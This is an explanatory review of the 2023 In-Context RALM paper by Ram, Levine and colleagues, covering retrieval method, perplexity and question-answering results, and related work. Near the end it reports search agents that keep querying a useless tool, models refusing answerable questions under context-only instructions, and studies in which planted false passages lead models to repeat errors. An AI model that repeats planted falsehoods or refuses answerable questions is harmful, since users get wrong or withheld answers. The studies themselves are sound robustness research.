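# "In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models" (2023), a paper by Ori Ram, Yoav Levine, Amnon Shashua and colleagues at AI21 Labs

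## The paper and the problem it addressed

*In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023), by Ori Ram, Yoav Levine and colleagues, describes a way to give a language model outside information without changing the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The authors found that a model predicts text better when a program first searches a collection for a relevant passage and puts that passage before the text the model is continuing. The improvement was about as large as that from using a model two to three times the size, and it required no training. The authors call the method In-Context RALM, short for retrieval-augmented language modelling; a plainer name is in-context retrieval.

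Ram and colleagues give an example from football. A model has to continue a text saying that the 2022 World Cup was the last with 32 teams, before the increase to some number. A model whose training data never mentioned the change can only guess the number, but it can almost copy the answer if a retrieved sentence about the 2026 tournament's 48 teams is placed before the text.

Ram and Levine are equal first authors, followed by Itay Dalmedigos, Dor Muhlgay, Amnon Shashua, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham. The paper lists all seven under AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that builds language models. They posted the preprint on 31 January 2023 and revised it twice that summer. The journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the final version in November 2023.

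### Prediction and perplexity

A language model works through a text from left to right. At each position it takes in the prefix, meaning everything before that point, and gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying together the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next yields the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

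Here $x_{<i}$ is the prefix of token $x_i$. To write new text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again.

Perplexity turns these probabilities into a score for how poorly the model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of minus the mean log-probability:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

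If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a retrieved passage raises the last probability from 1/8 to 1/2 and leaves the others unchanged, perplexity drops to about 2.5. In real text, one fact has a much smaller effect, because most tokens, such as a comma or "of", don't depend on any fact. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts a given text, so a model that predicts a false sentence well gets a good score for it.

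### Finding the passage

A retriever is a program that selects passages from a collection in response to a query. In this paper, the query is the last part of the prefix.

One of the retrievers the authors tried, BM25, is decades old and involves no neural network. It ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In the form written out in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), the score of a passage $d$ for a query $q$ is

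$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

where $f(t,d)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the passage's length, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. IDF, the inverse document frequency, supplies the weight for rarity. In a collection of a million passages, a common version of it gives a word that occurs in ten passages a weight of about 11.5, and a word that occurs in half of them about 0.7. The fraction deals with repetition. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence counts as 1 and two count as 1.375, and no amount of repetition gets past 2.2. The constant $b$ sets how heavily the formula marks down long passages.

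A dense retriever tries to compare texts by meaning. A neural network turns every passage into a vector in advance, then turns the query into another vector, and the retriever returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) gives the example of someone asking who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings*, when the passage with the answer calls Sauron a villain. BM25 doesn't count "bad guy" and "villain" as a match because the words differ, while a dense retriever can place the two close together. But someone has to train the neural network and then run it over the whole collection.

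### Three weaknesses and a known remedy

Ram and colleagues start from three weaknesses of ordinary language models. The models give no sources for what they write, lack information about events after their training unless they are retrained, and make factual errors. The researchers consider factual errors the most important weakness and say these get worse in uncommon domains and with private data.

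These problems were already known in 2023. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) objected that language models cannot easily revise what they have stored, offer little insight into their predictions, and produce "hallucinations". *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, a 2026 paper, still motivates retrieval on the grounds that a model's knowledge is costly to update and difficult to trace to its source.

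The newer part of the argument is about why retrieval had not been adopted. Researchers had shown that it helps, yet AI21 Labs wrote in *Grounding Language Models In-Context*, its web post about the paper, that it was "in practice not deployed alongside leading LMs". Ram and colleagues attribute this to the need to alter or retrain the model. They call this a likely reason but cite no survey of adoption, so it is best read as an informed guess. It is easy to check whether the earlier methods required such changes.

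### What the earlier methods cost

Any retrieval system has to select documents and then get them into the prediction somehow. Most of the expense was in the second job.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, left the model's weights alone and built an enormous lookup table beside it. They ran the model once over a collection and stored, for every single token, the vector the model had computed for the preceding text, together with the token itself. To make a prediction, the system computes the vector for the current prefix, finds the nearest stored vectors (1,024 of them in the experiments) and sees which tokens followed. Closer neighbours count for more. That gives a second set of probabilities, which the system mixes with the model's own in a proportion $\lambda$:

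$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12. A model trained on 100 million tokens and given a table built from 3 billion also beat a model trained on all 3 billion, with a perplexity of 13.73 against 15.17.

Storing the vectors takes a lot of space. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, put the vectors for Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens at 15 terabytes. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each vector to 64 bytes for the search, which would bring Wikipedia down to about a quarter of a terabyte, but they got their best WikiText-103 scores by using the full vectors for the final distances. A more fundamental limit is that the mixing happens after the network has finished, so the network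 never processes the retrieved text and can't reason about it.

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) fed the retrieved text to the network and trained the network and the retriever together. Its model fills in blanks rather than continuing a text. Given a blank in "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", training should reward the retriever for finding a document about the pyramidion, because that document makes the right word more probable. A document's score goes up when it helps more than the retriever's choices do on average. The drawback is that each update to the retriever makes the stored vectors for millions of documents slightly out of date, so a second process has to recompute the whole index every several hundred training steps.

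Lewis and colleagues, whose 2020 paper popularised the name retrieval-augmented generation, avoided the rebuilding by keeping the passage vectors fixed. Their system searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, joined what it found to the input, and passed the result to BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They still trained BART and the half of the retriever that encodes the query. Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of generated quiz questions and judged the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of cases and BART alone more factual in 7.1%.

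Adding retrieved text to a language model's input, the most visible feature of in-context retrieval, goes back at least to 2020. Ram and colleagues did this without the training that earlier work had used.

Ram and colleagues name RETRO, the system of Borgeaud and colleagues, as the work closest to theirs. RETRO cuts a text into chunks of 64 tokens and, after each chunk, looks up similar chunks in a database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens. A small extra network encodes the retrieved chunks. New layers inside the main network then let the tokens of the next chunk draw on that encoding, through an operation called chunked cross-attention. With 7.5 billion parameters, RETRO beat Jurassic-1, AI21's 178-billion-parameter model, on most of the test sets in a large benchmark called the Pile.

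RETRO's new layers have to be trained, and Borgeaud and colleagues usually trained the entire model from scratch. But they also showed that they could freeze an existing model and train only the added parts, which made up less than 10% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter case. This took 3% as many text sequences as the original training, and the results came close to those of training from scratch. When Ram and colleagues blame RETRO's slow adoption on "dedicated retraining", they make the retraining sound more demanding than it had to be.

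The cheaper route still requires access to the model's weights. In early 2023 many of the strongest models were available only through an API, an interface that lets customers send text to a model on a company's servers and get text back, sometimes with probabilities attached. The nearest-neighbour method needs the model's internal vector for every prefix, which such an API does not return. REALM and the system of Lewis and colleagues adjust the model's weights, which customers cannot access directly, and RETRO needs new layers inside the network. A provider might sell fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data), but that would only adjust the weights, not add the layers RETRO needs.

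Even when a model's weights were public, fine-tuning it could be prohibitively expensive. *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) cites a requirement of 72 graphics processors at $15,000 each, over $1 million in total, to fine-tune the open model BLOOM-176B. Sending a longer prompt doesn't require this hardware.

Ram and colleagues overstate the novelty of their approach when they write that "all prior work involves training the LM", referring to systems that retrieve text and have a model read it. Ten months earlier, in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) had conditioned a model on Google Search results using only a prompt with a few worked examples. It answered questions better than models of similar or even larger size that answered without retrieved text. The novelty of in-context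 retrieval is therefore narrower, and lies in applying the idea to running text, where nobody has asked a question and the system has to keep working out what to look up as the text continues.

### REPLUG, the concurrent paper

Shi and colleagues posted REPLUG in the same month, January 2023, and the core idea is the same: put retrieved text in front of the input and leave the model frozen. They handle several documents differently, though. REPLUG retrieves ten, puts each one separately before the input, runs the model ten times and averages the predictions:

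$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{d}\lambda(d,x)\,p(y\mid d\circ x)$$

The sum runs over the retrieved documents, $d\circ x$ is a document followed by the input, and the weight $\lambda(d,x)$ is larger for documents that the retriever scored as more similar. This avoids the limit on input length but requires ten runs.

A second version, REPLUG LSR, also trains the retriever while keeping the language model frozen. For each retrieved document, the system records how probable the true continuation becomes with that document in front, and training pushes the retriever's ranking towards those values. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, bits per byte, a measure closely related to perplexity, improved by an average of 4.7% with the untrained retriever and 7.7% with the trained one. Shi and colleagues also tried averaging over random documents, which made predictions worse, so averaging alone does not explain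 the gain.

Ram and colleagues describe REPLUG's results as "based on training a dedicated retriever". That is true only of REPLUG's second version, and more than half of the average gain was achieved before any training. The two papers therefore overlap more than this description implies.

Ram and colleagues studied which ready-made retriever suits text prediction, how often to search, and how much of the prefix to search with. They also added reranking, in which a second model reorders the retriever's top passages before the system chooses one. Shi and colleagues contributed the averaging of predictions, the trained retriever, and tests on GPT-3 and Codex, which were accessed through an API. Ram and colleagues ran all their experiments on openly available models. Their argument for API use is sound, since the basic method needs only the ability to send text, but Shi and colleagues demonstrated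 it. REPLUG also requires the API to return probabilities, because it averages predictions.

Later in 2023, Lin, Chen and colleagues, in *RA-DIT*, treated the two papers as one approach and measured how much performance it loses by not fine-tuning the model. They used LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, with no worked examples in the prompt. Its average score on four knowledge-heavy benchmarks was 32.9 without retrieval, 45.1 with REPLUG-style retrieval, and 49.1 after they fine-tuned both the model and the retriever. About three quarters of the total improvement therefore came without changing the model.

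## Adding retrieved text to the prompt: steps, choices and measured gains

In-context retrieval is a loop that runs outside the language model. Before it starts, the text collection must be split into passages, and Ram and colleagues used non-overlapping ones of 100 words, which usually come to fewer than 150 tokens. For the tests on WikiText-103, they searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They first removed the 120 articles used for development and testing so that the retriever could not find the text the model was supposed to predict.

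The program then repeats four steps:

1. Take the last ℓ tokens of the prefix as a search query.
2. Run the retriever and keep its top passage.
3. Put that passage in front of the prefix, in place of the previous one. If the total exceeds the model's limit (1,024 tokens in these experiments), cut tokens from the start of the prefix.
4. Let the model generate s tokens, add them to the prefix and return to step 1.

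In the World Cup example, the prefix stops just before the new number of teams. The whole prefix is short enough to use as the query, and it shares "World", "Cup" and "teams" with a sentence about the expansion to 48 teams in 2026. The program puts that sentence before the prefix, and the model continues with something like "48 in the 2026". After four tokens, the program searches again with a query that includes the new words.

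Slightly rearranged, the formula that Ram and colleagues give for the probability of a text is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta\left(x_t\mid[r_j;\,x_{<t}]\right),\qquad j=\left\lfloor\frac{t-1}{s}\right\rfloor$$

where $r_j$ is the passage that the retriever returns for search number $j$, whose query consists of tokens $x_{s\cdot j-\ell+1}$ to $x_{s\cdot j}$. Square brackets mean that one text follows the other, and $\theta$ stands for the model's unchanged weights. The searches are numbered from 0. Because $j$ is rounded down, it goes up by one only after every s tokens, so s tokens share a passage.

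### Retriever, query length and stride

BM25 clearly outperformed all three dense retrievers that Ram and colleagues tried on WikiText-103, and it needs the least compute of the four. One dense retriever used the averaged output of BERT, the network RETRO uses for its searches. The other two, Contriever and Spider, had learned to match passages without labelled examples. The comparison covered only ready-made retrievers, so a dense retriever trained for text prediction might still do better than BM25.

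The best query length was 32 tokens for BM25 and 64 for the dense retrievers. Ram, Levine and colleagues conjecture that a very short query leaves out too much context, while a long one gives too little weight to the most recent words, which matter most for what comes next. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found a similar result with a different model and task. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions that require two facts, using BM25 for retrieval. It answered 43.2% correctly when the query was the last 16 tokens, 43.6% with the last 32, 40.0% with the last 48 and 39.0% with everything written so far.

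Ram and colleagues tested strides from 1 to 64 tokens and found that predictions improved as searches became more frequent. They chose s = 4 to limit computation. RETRO's 64-token chunks set both its stride and its query length, but choosing the two separately improved results. With s = 4 and ℓ = 32, each query keeps 28 tokens from the previous one, which gives the retriever both new words and some context.

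### What the searches cost

A 1,000-token text takes 250 searches at s = 4 and about 16 at s = 64. Searching is only part of the added computation. A language model normally processes each token once and caches the results, called keys and values, for later steps. *Tessera* (2026), a paper on serving such systems, explains that a token's keys and values depend on its position and on everything before it, so a new passage at the front makes the whole cache unusable.

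At s = 4, the model has to reprocess about 125,000 prefix tokens in the course of writing 1,000, plus the passages themselves. At s = 64 the figure is under 8,000. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *FlashBack*, put the arithmetic for recomputing the keys and values at

$$C=\frac{2\,T(T+s)\,b\,h^2\,l}{s}$$

for a text of $T$ tokens, a batch of $b$ texts, and a network with $l$ layers and vectors of length $h$. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this cost. The delay grows more slowly than the token counts suggest, because a graphics processor can handle known tokens in parallel.

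Putting the passage after the prefix keeps the prefix's cache valid. Liu and colleagues found this up to four times faster with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but it made predictions much worse. The perplexity of OPT-6.7B on WikiText-2 was 12.3 without retrieval, 11.2 with the passage in front and 68.3 with the passage at the end. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights brought the last figure down to 8.6, close to the 8.2 that the same fine-tuning achieved with the passage in front. The faster position therefore needs the kind of training that in-context retrieval was meant to avoid. Repairing the cache has not solved the problem either. In *SAFE-KV* (2026), faithful repair still meant re-encoding more than 90% of the context.

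The searches can be made faster without changing the output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Language Model Serving with Speculation*, used the setup that searches every four tokens as their baseline and noticed that successive searches often return the same passages. Their program predicts the next passage from those it has already fetched, continues generating, and checks several predictions against the full collection at once. If a prediction was wrong, it regenerates the text from that point. This made generation 1.31 to 1.77 times faster with BM25 and 1.75 to 2.39 times faster with an exact dense retriever, where searching had taken up more of the time.

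### Reranking

BM25 ignores word order and gives the end of a query no more weight than the beginning, even though the end matters more, so its top-ranked passage is often not the most useful one. Ram and colleagues measured the room for improvement by choosing, from BM25's top 16 passages, the one that made the true continuation most probable. This brought perplexity well below the level reached with BM25's top-ranked passage. No real system can choose passages this way, because the continuation isn't available in advance, but the researchers built two rerankers that approximate it.

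The zero-shot reranker needs no training. It sets aside the last $s'$ tokens of the prefix, which are already known, and picks the passage that best predicts them:

$$\hat{i}=\arg\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,k\}}\;p_\phi\!\left(x_{s\cdot j-s'+1},\dots,x_{s\cdot j}\,\middle|\,\left[d_i;\,x_{\le s\cdot j-s'}\right]\right)$$

Here $d_1,\dots,d_k$ are BM25's top $k=16$ passages, and $s'=16$ worked best. The assumption is that a passage that helps predict the last 16 tokens will also help predict the next four. The scoring model $\phi$ can differ from the model that generates the text. Using GPT-2 110M to score passages for GPT-2 1.5B gave a perplexity of 16.2, compared with 16.1 when the larger model was used for both. A small open model can therefore rerank passages for a large model whose API returns no probabilities.

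The second reranker is a trained classifier built on RoBERTa-base, a network that encodes text. It reads the prefix and one passage and produces a score, and a softmax turns the 16 scores into probabilities $p_{\text{rank}}$. Its training loss is

$$-\log\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{\text{rank}}(d_i\mid x_{\le s\cdot j})\;p_\theta(y\mid[d_i;\,x_{\le s\cdot j}])$$

where $y$ is the true continuation. Suppose there are only two passages, and the language model gives the continuation a probability of 0.2 with the first and 0.05 with the second. A classifier that splits its weight evenly has a loss of 2.08. If it puts 90% on the first passage, the loss drops to 1.69. Training thus teaches it to prefer passages that help the model, and nobody has to label any.

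Ram and colleagues made 300,000 training examples from WikiText-103, with probabilities from GPT-2 110M. The reranker trained on them helped all four sizes of GPT-2, but they tested it only on WikiText-103, and it needs training text from the domain where it will be used. Both rerankers also require a lot of computation. With 250 searches per 1,000 tokens of text, scoring 16 passages per search takes 4,000 passes through the scoring model.

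### The perplexity results

These are the WikiText-103 results for GPT-2, with s = 4 and ℓ = 32:

| GPT-2 size | No retrieval | BM25 | BM25 + zero-shot reranking | BM25 + trained reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110M | 37.5 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| 345M | 26.3 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| 762M | 22.0 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| 1.5B | 20.0 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 15.4 |

BM25 retrieval lowers the 345M model's perplexity from 26.3 to 21.5, which means the model gives each correct word about 22% more probability on (geometric) average. That is enough to outperform the 762M model without retrieval. Trained reranking adds a smaller gain, which puts the 345M model narrowly ahead of the 1.5B model without retrieval. These tests always take the query from real, human-written text, whereas a model writing freely would have its own mistakes in the queries.

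The paper's main claim is that adding BM25 retrieval improves a language model as much as making it two to three times larger, "across all the examined corpora". The tables allow 21 comparisons between a model with BM25 and the next larger model in its family without BM25. The smaller model does as well or better in 13 of them.

The claim holds best for the mid-sized GPT-2 models. With retrieval, the 345M and 762M models match the next size up in nine of ten comparisons. The exception is the 345M model on ArXiv papers, where its perplexity is 8.6 against the larger model's 8.4. GPT-2 110M matches the 345M model, which is slightly more than three times as large, only on the legal texts of FreeLaw. GPT-Neo 2.7B with retrieval has a perplexity of 12.8 on WikiText-103, short of GPT-J 6B's 11.6, but the smaller model matches the larger one in the other three comparisons in that group.

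Retrieval does not bring either of the two smaller LLaMA models level with the next larger one. LLaMA-7B with retrieval has a perplexity of 8.8 (lower is better), while LLaMA-13B without it has 8.5. LLaMA-13B with retrieval has 7.6, still much higher than the 6.3 of LLaMA-33B without it. LLaMA-33B hardly benefits from retrieval, going from 6.3 to 6.1. Ram and colleagues nonetheless cite the LLaMA table as evidence that the trend holds for larger models. The OPT results are better evidence, because a 6.7B model with retrieval matched a 66B model without it.

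The drop in perplexity is easier to interpret than the equivalent increase in model size, because a modest gain counts as a huge increase in size when the larger models in a family are only a little better than the smaller ones. On WikiText-103, perplexity fell by between 11% and 21% for every model in the tables up to 13B, and by 3% for LLaMA-33B. LLaMA-33B may have gained little because it had already learned much of Wikipedia in training, though OPT and GPT-Neo had trained on Wikipedia too. A single model is weak evidence that the benefit fades as models get stronger, but it is a reason not to assume that much stronger models would gain as much as GPT-2 did.

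### Shared words or shared meaning

In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) investigated why a word-matching program would beat neural networks designed to capture meaning, using their own 630-million-parameter version of RETRO. For each chunk of text, they compared the drop in perplexity from retrieval with two measures of similarity between the chunk and the retrieved text. The drop had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the share of words in common and 0.33 with closeness in meaning, as measured by a neural network.

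Ram and colleagues then replaced the dense retriever with BM25 without retraining the model. Perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with the dense retriever and 8.95 with BM25. Only 17.6% of BM25's top four results appeared among the dense retriever's top 100.

This fits the success of BM25 in in-context retrieval, and it suggests that a good part of the perplexity gain comes from copying. Copying is sometimes what a user wants, as with the "48" in the World Cup example. But a model can also lower its perplexity by copying names, stock phrases and quotations that have no bearing on whether a statement is true. This may explain why BM25 cut the perplexity of GPT-2 110M by 26% on FreeLaw, where court opinions repeat standard wording and quote each other, but by only 9% on ArXiv.

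The evidence does not establish that in-context retrieval helps only through copying. Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested only RETRO, which takes in retrieved text through separate layers, whereas in-context retrieval passes it through the entire network. They expect their result to apply to similar systems, but Ram and colleagues did not measure word overlap in theirs. The gains from reranking don't settle the question either, because a reranker could find more useful passages by matching meaning or just by choosing ones that share more words with the upcoming text.

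### Searching only when needed

Ram and colleagues ended by suggesting that systems save time and money by searching less often, for instance only when "a specialized model predicts that retrieval is needed". Within months, Jiang and colleagues had built FLARE, which uses the language model's own confidence instead of a second model. The model drafts its next sentence without a new search, and the sentence stays if every token in it has a high enough probability. Otherwise the program searches with the draft, leaving out the doubtful words, and the model writes the sentence again. In their example, a draft names the wrong university for Joe Biden, and leaving that name in would make the retriever search for the wrong university.

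On the two-fact questions, FLARE answered 51.0% correctly, against 43.2% for searching at fixed intervals and 39.4% for searching once at the start. The fixed-interval system searched every 16 tokens with 16-token queries, so the comparison did not test the settings that Ram and colleagues recommend. Most of the improvement seems to have come from what FLARE searched for. With a search before every sentence, accuracy was 48.8% when the query was a draft of the next sentence and 39.0% when it was the previous sentence.

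On that task, accuracy levelled off once the program searched for about 60% of sentences, so the main benefit of searching less often was fewer searches. On a set of yes/no questions that rely on common sense, however, accuracy fell when the program searched for more than half of the sentences. More frequent retrieval improved perplexity at every stride tested, but it does not improve results on every task.

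*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a "specialized model" of this kind, a trained predictor that decides when to search, along with a small text generator that writes the query. But letting the language model decide both when to search and what to search for has been more influential. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, and rewarded only correct final answers. The model reasons in writing and can put a query between special markers at any point. The program then runs the search and adds the results to the end of the text, so the cache for everything before them remains valid.

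A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.1% on seven sets of questions. A model without this training that retrieved once averaged 30.4%, and a model given the same kind of training without search averaged 27.6%. The drawback is that this training changes the language model, which In-Context RALM leaves as it is.

Such agents are poor at judging when to stop searching. According to *SAAS* (2026), rewarding only the final answer makes agents search by default, and redundant searches rose to about 50% during training. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues gave nine models access to search. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which the models correctly declined to answer unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini make up to 19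 searches, its accuracy peaked at around seven.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. The agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time, yet most kept searching until they ran out of allowed steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions and then chose to answer just one of them, though it got 114 right when forced to answer at that point. Only Claude Sonnet 5 showed some tendency to stop on the evidence without being prompted. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt helped little. Having the surrounding program enforce the rule, by allowing only a final answer after five useless results in a row, raised Haiku's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8% across a mix of working and failing sources.

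## Testing the claims about factual accuracy and attribution

Ram and colleagues claimed that retrieval helps with source attribution and factual accuracy as well as prediction. In an early version hosted by AI21, they wrote that retrieval-augmented methods improve language modelling "while also providing a natural source attribution mechanism", but they tested only prediction, on five collections of text. In the August 2023 version, they added that such methods "can mitigate the problem of factually inaccurate text generation". They also added a question-answering test and cited a companion paper as evidence on factuality. Both claims appear in the journal abstract.

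Both sentences are about retrieval-augmented methods in general, and "can mitigate" does not specify how large the effect is. AI21 Labs was less cautious in its web post, which presents in-context retrieval itself as a way of "attributing the text it generates to its sources".

### The question-answering test

Ram and colleagues gave three unchanged LLaMA models questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and TriviaQA (trivia questions from the web). With retrieval, the prompt contained two Wikipedia passages, an instruction to answer based on them, and the question. They scored the answers by exact match, the percentage that match a reference answer.

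| Model | Natural Questions, no passages | Natural Questions, two passages | TriviaQA, no passages | TriviaQA, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.3 | 28.0 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 12.0 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 13.7 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 62.7 |

On Natural Questions, the smallest model with retrieved passages scored twice as high as the largest model without them. The gains on TriviaQA were smaller and shrank as model size increased, from 8.5 points for the 7B model to 4.4 for the 33B model, probably because the larger models already knew more of the answers. These results are much better evidence about accuracy than perplexity is, and they show that a model can use retrieved passages without being trained to.

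Exact match may slightly overstate the benefit of retrieval. It marks a correct answer wrong if the wording differs from the reference. The reference answers in Natural Questions are phrases that annotators picked out of Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia passage can supply the expected wording as well as the fact. Ram and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

The choice of retriever matters more. Ram and colleagues recommended BM25 for running text, but for this test they used DPR, the dense retriever introduced in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Its developers trained it on questions paired with passages that answer them, including 58,880 questions from Natural Questions and 60,413 from TriviaQA. They trained some versions on a single set of questions and another on several sets combined, and Ram and colleagues did not specify which version they used. DPR was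 "off-the-shelf" in that nobody trained it for this experiment, but it had already been trained on similar questions, though not on the test questions themselves.

DPR's training gave it a large advantage over BM25. On Natural Questions, its top five passages contained the answer for 65.2% of questions, compared with 42.9% for BM25. A company that uses BM25 to search its own documents can therefore expect smaller gains than the table shows. It may not need much training data to close the gap, since DPR beat BM25 on Natural Questions after training on 1,000 examples.

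### FACTOR: true and false completions

Ram and colleagues designed their method for running text, which is very different from short answers to trivia questions. The companion paper, *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023), introduced a test closer to that use. The test, FACTOR, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true sentence than to similar false ones.

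Each example starts with the opening of a real document, $t$. The true completion is the document's own next sentence. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote false variants of it, and automatic filters removed those that were ungrammatical or did not contradict the original. In one example, the true sentence has a judge becoming Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. One false variant changes the year to 1987, and another has him declining the post. The model under test sees one true and three false completions, and its choice is the one with the highest average log-probability per token:

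$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c}\frac{\log p(c\mid t)}{|c|}$$

Random guessing would score 25%. The best model without retrieval, GPT-NeoX-20B, scored 58.0% on the Wikipedia version, which has 2,994 examples. Annotators checked a sample of the false completions in that version and found that 97.6% were indeed false but only 87.4% were self-consistent. A model could therefore reject about one in eight of them without knowing the fact.

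Muhlgay and colleagues then added in-context retrieval, searching Wikipedia with BM25 every eight tokens, with the test articles removed from the collection. Every GPT-Neo and OPT model they tried improved. The relative gains were smaller than the relative perplexity gains Ram and colleagues had reported, which makes sense if part of the perplexity gain comes from copied wording. The true and false completions share most of their words, so predicting the shared words better does little to separate them.

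A model with better perplexity can even be less factually accurate. GPT-J 6B had a slightly better perplexity on Wikipedia than OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6), but scored lower on FACTOR (53.5% against 57.7%). To see which measure better reflected what the models write, Muhlgay and colleagues had both continue Wikipedia sentences from just before the fact being tested. Annotators judged about 1,000 continuations and set aside more than half because they did not address the fact. Of the rest, 24.8% of GPT-J's were true, compared with 38.8% of OPT-66B's.

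Neither model used retrieval in this human check. The check supports FACTOR as a measure, though only for two models, and it did not test whether retrieval makes written text more accurate. Ram and colleagues cite the companion paper as showing that their method improves factuality. Its evidence is that models with retrieval more often assign a higher probability to a true sentence written by someone else than to false alternatives. That is a real improvement, but neither paper compares how many false statements a model writes with and without retrieval, as Lewis and colleagues had done on a small scale for their trained system in 2020.

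### When passages mislead a model

A higher average can also hide questions that the model would have answered correctly without help. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), researchers separated the questions a model could answer alone from those it could not, then added passages to both. The net change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=p_{\text{unknown}}\,\Delta_{\text{unknown}}+p_{\text{known}}\,\Delta_{\text{known}}$$

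where each $p$ is a share of the questions and each $\Delta$ a change in percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.0 points on the 81.5% of questions it did not know and lost 51.2 points on the 18.5% it did, for a net loss of 3.0. Even when the retrieved passages always included the right one, it lost 41.6 points on known questions and gained only 4.2 overall. The LLaMA results show that a net loss is not inevitable. But the formula also shows why retrieval can become riskier as models improve, since a model that knows more has more correct answers to lose.

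Passages that lack the answer can themselves lower a model's accuracy. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a test in which the model received four worked examples and a factual question, with or without related documents that did not contain the answer. Adding the documents cut its scores by 30–40%. Training on examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%, but in-context retrieval is meant to work without such training. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a larger effect from *Sufficient Context* (2024), where the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with context that was insufficient to answer the question.

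Strict instructions can produce the opposite failure, in which a model declines a question it could answer without passages. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), researchers told a model to answer only from its context and gave it three true but off-topic passages. It declined to answer in all 147 runs. It was also about six points more accurate with no passages than with the ones the retriever normally found, although the two conditions needed different instructions. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages and replied "Not enough information" with them.

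A passage that contains only part of the answer is harder for models to handle. *CLADE* (2026) asked three models of 7–8 billion parameters 856 biomedical questions and supplied passages that named only the family the answer belongs to. The models declined to answer 13.8 percentage points less often than when the passages contained nothing about the answer. About half of the extra answers were wrong, and accuracy on the questions the models answered fell from 84–95% to 45–59%.

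False passages cause the most trouble because they look sufficient. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) took a passage that answers a question, replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one, and mixed the passage with four others that did not contain the answer. In one example, Anne Archer replaced the singer Tami Lynn. Setiawan instructed three unchanged models of 3.8–8 billion parameters to decline if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when the altered passage was present. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first made little difference. Comparing each answer with the model's answer from memory, and declining when the two disagreed, cut the 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers.

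A false passage can lower accuracy even when a correct one is retrieved with it. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) took retrieved documents that could answer a set of medical questions and altered a single document to conflict with the answer. Accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8%. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of distracting passages and found that much of the total loss in accuracy came with the first 10% of them. A filter that catches most of the bad passages may therefore recover little of the lost accuracy.

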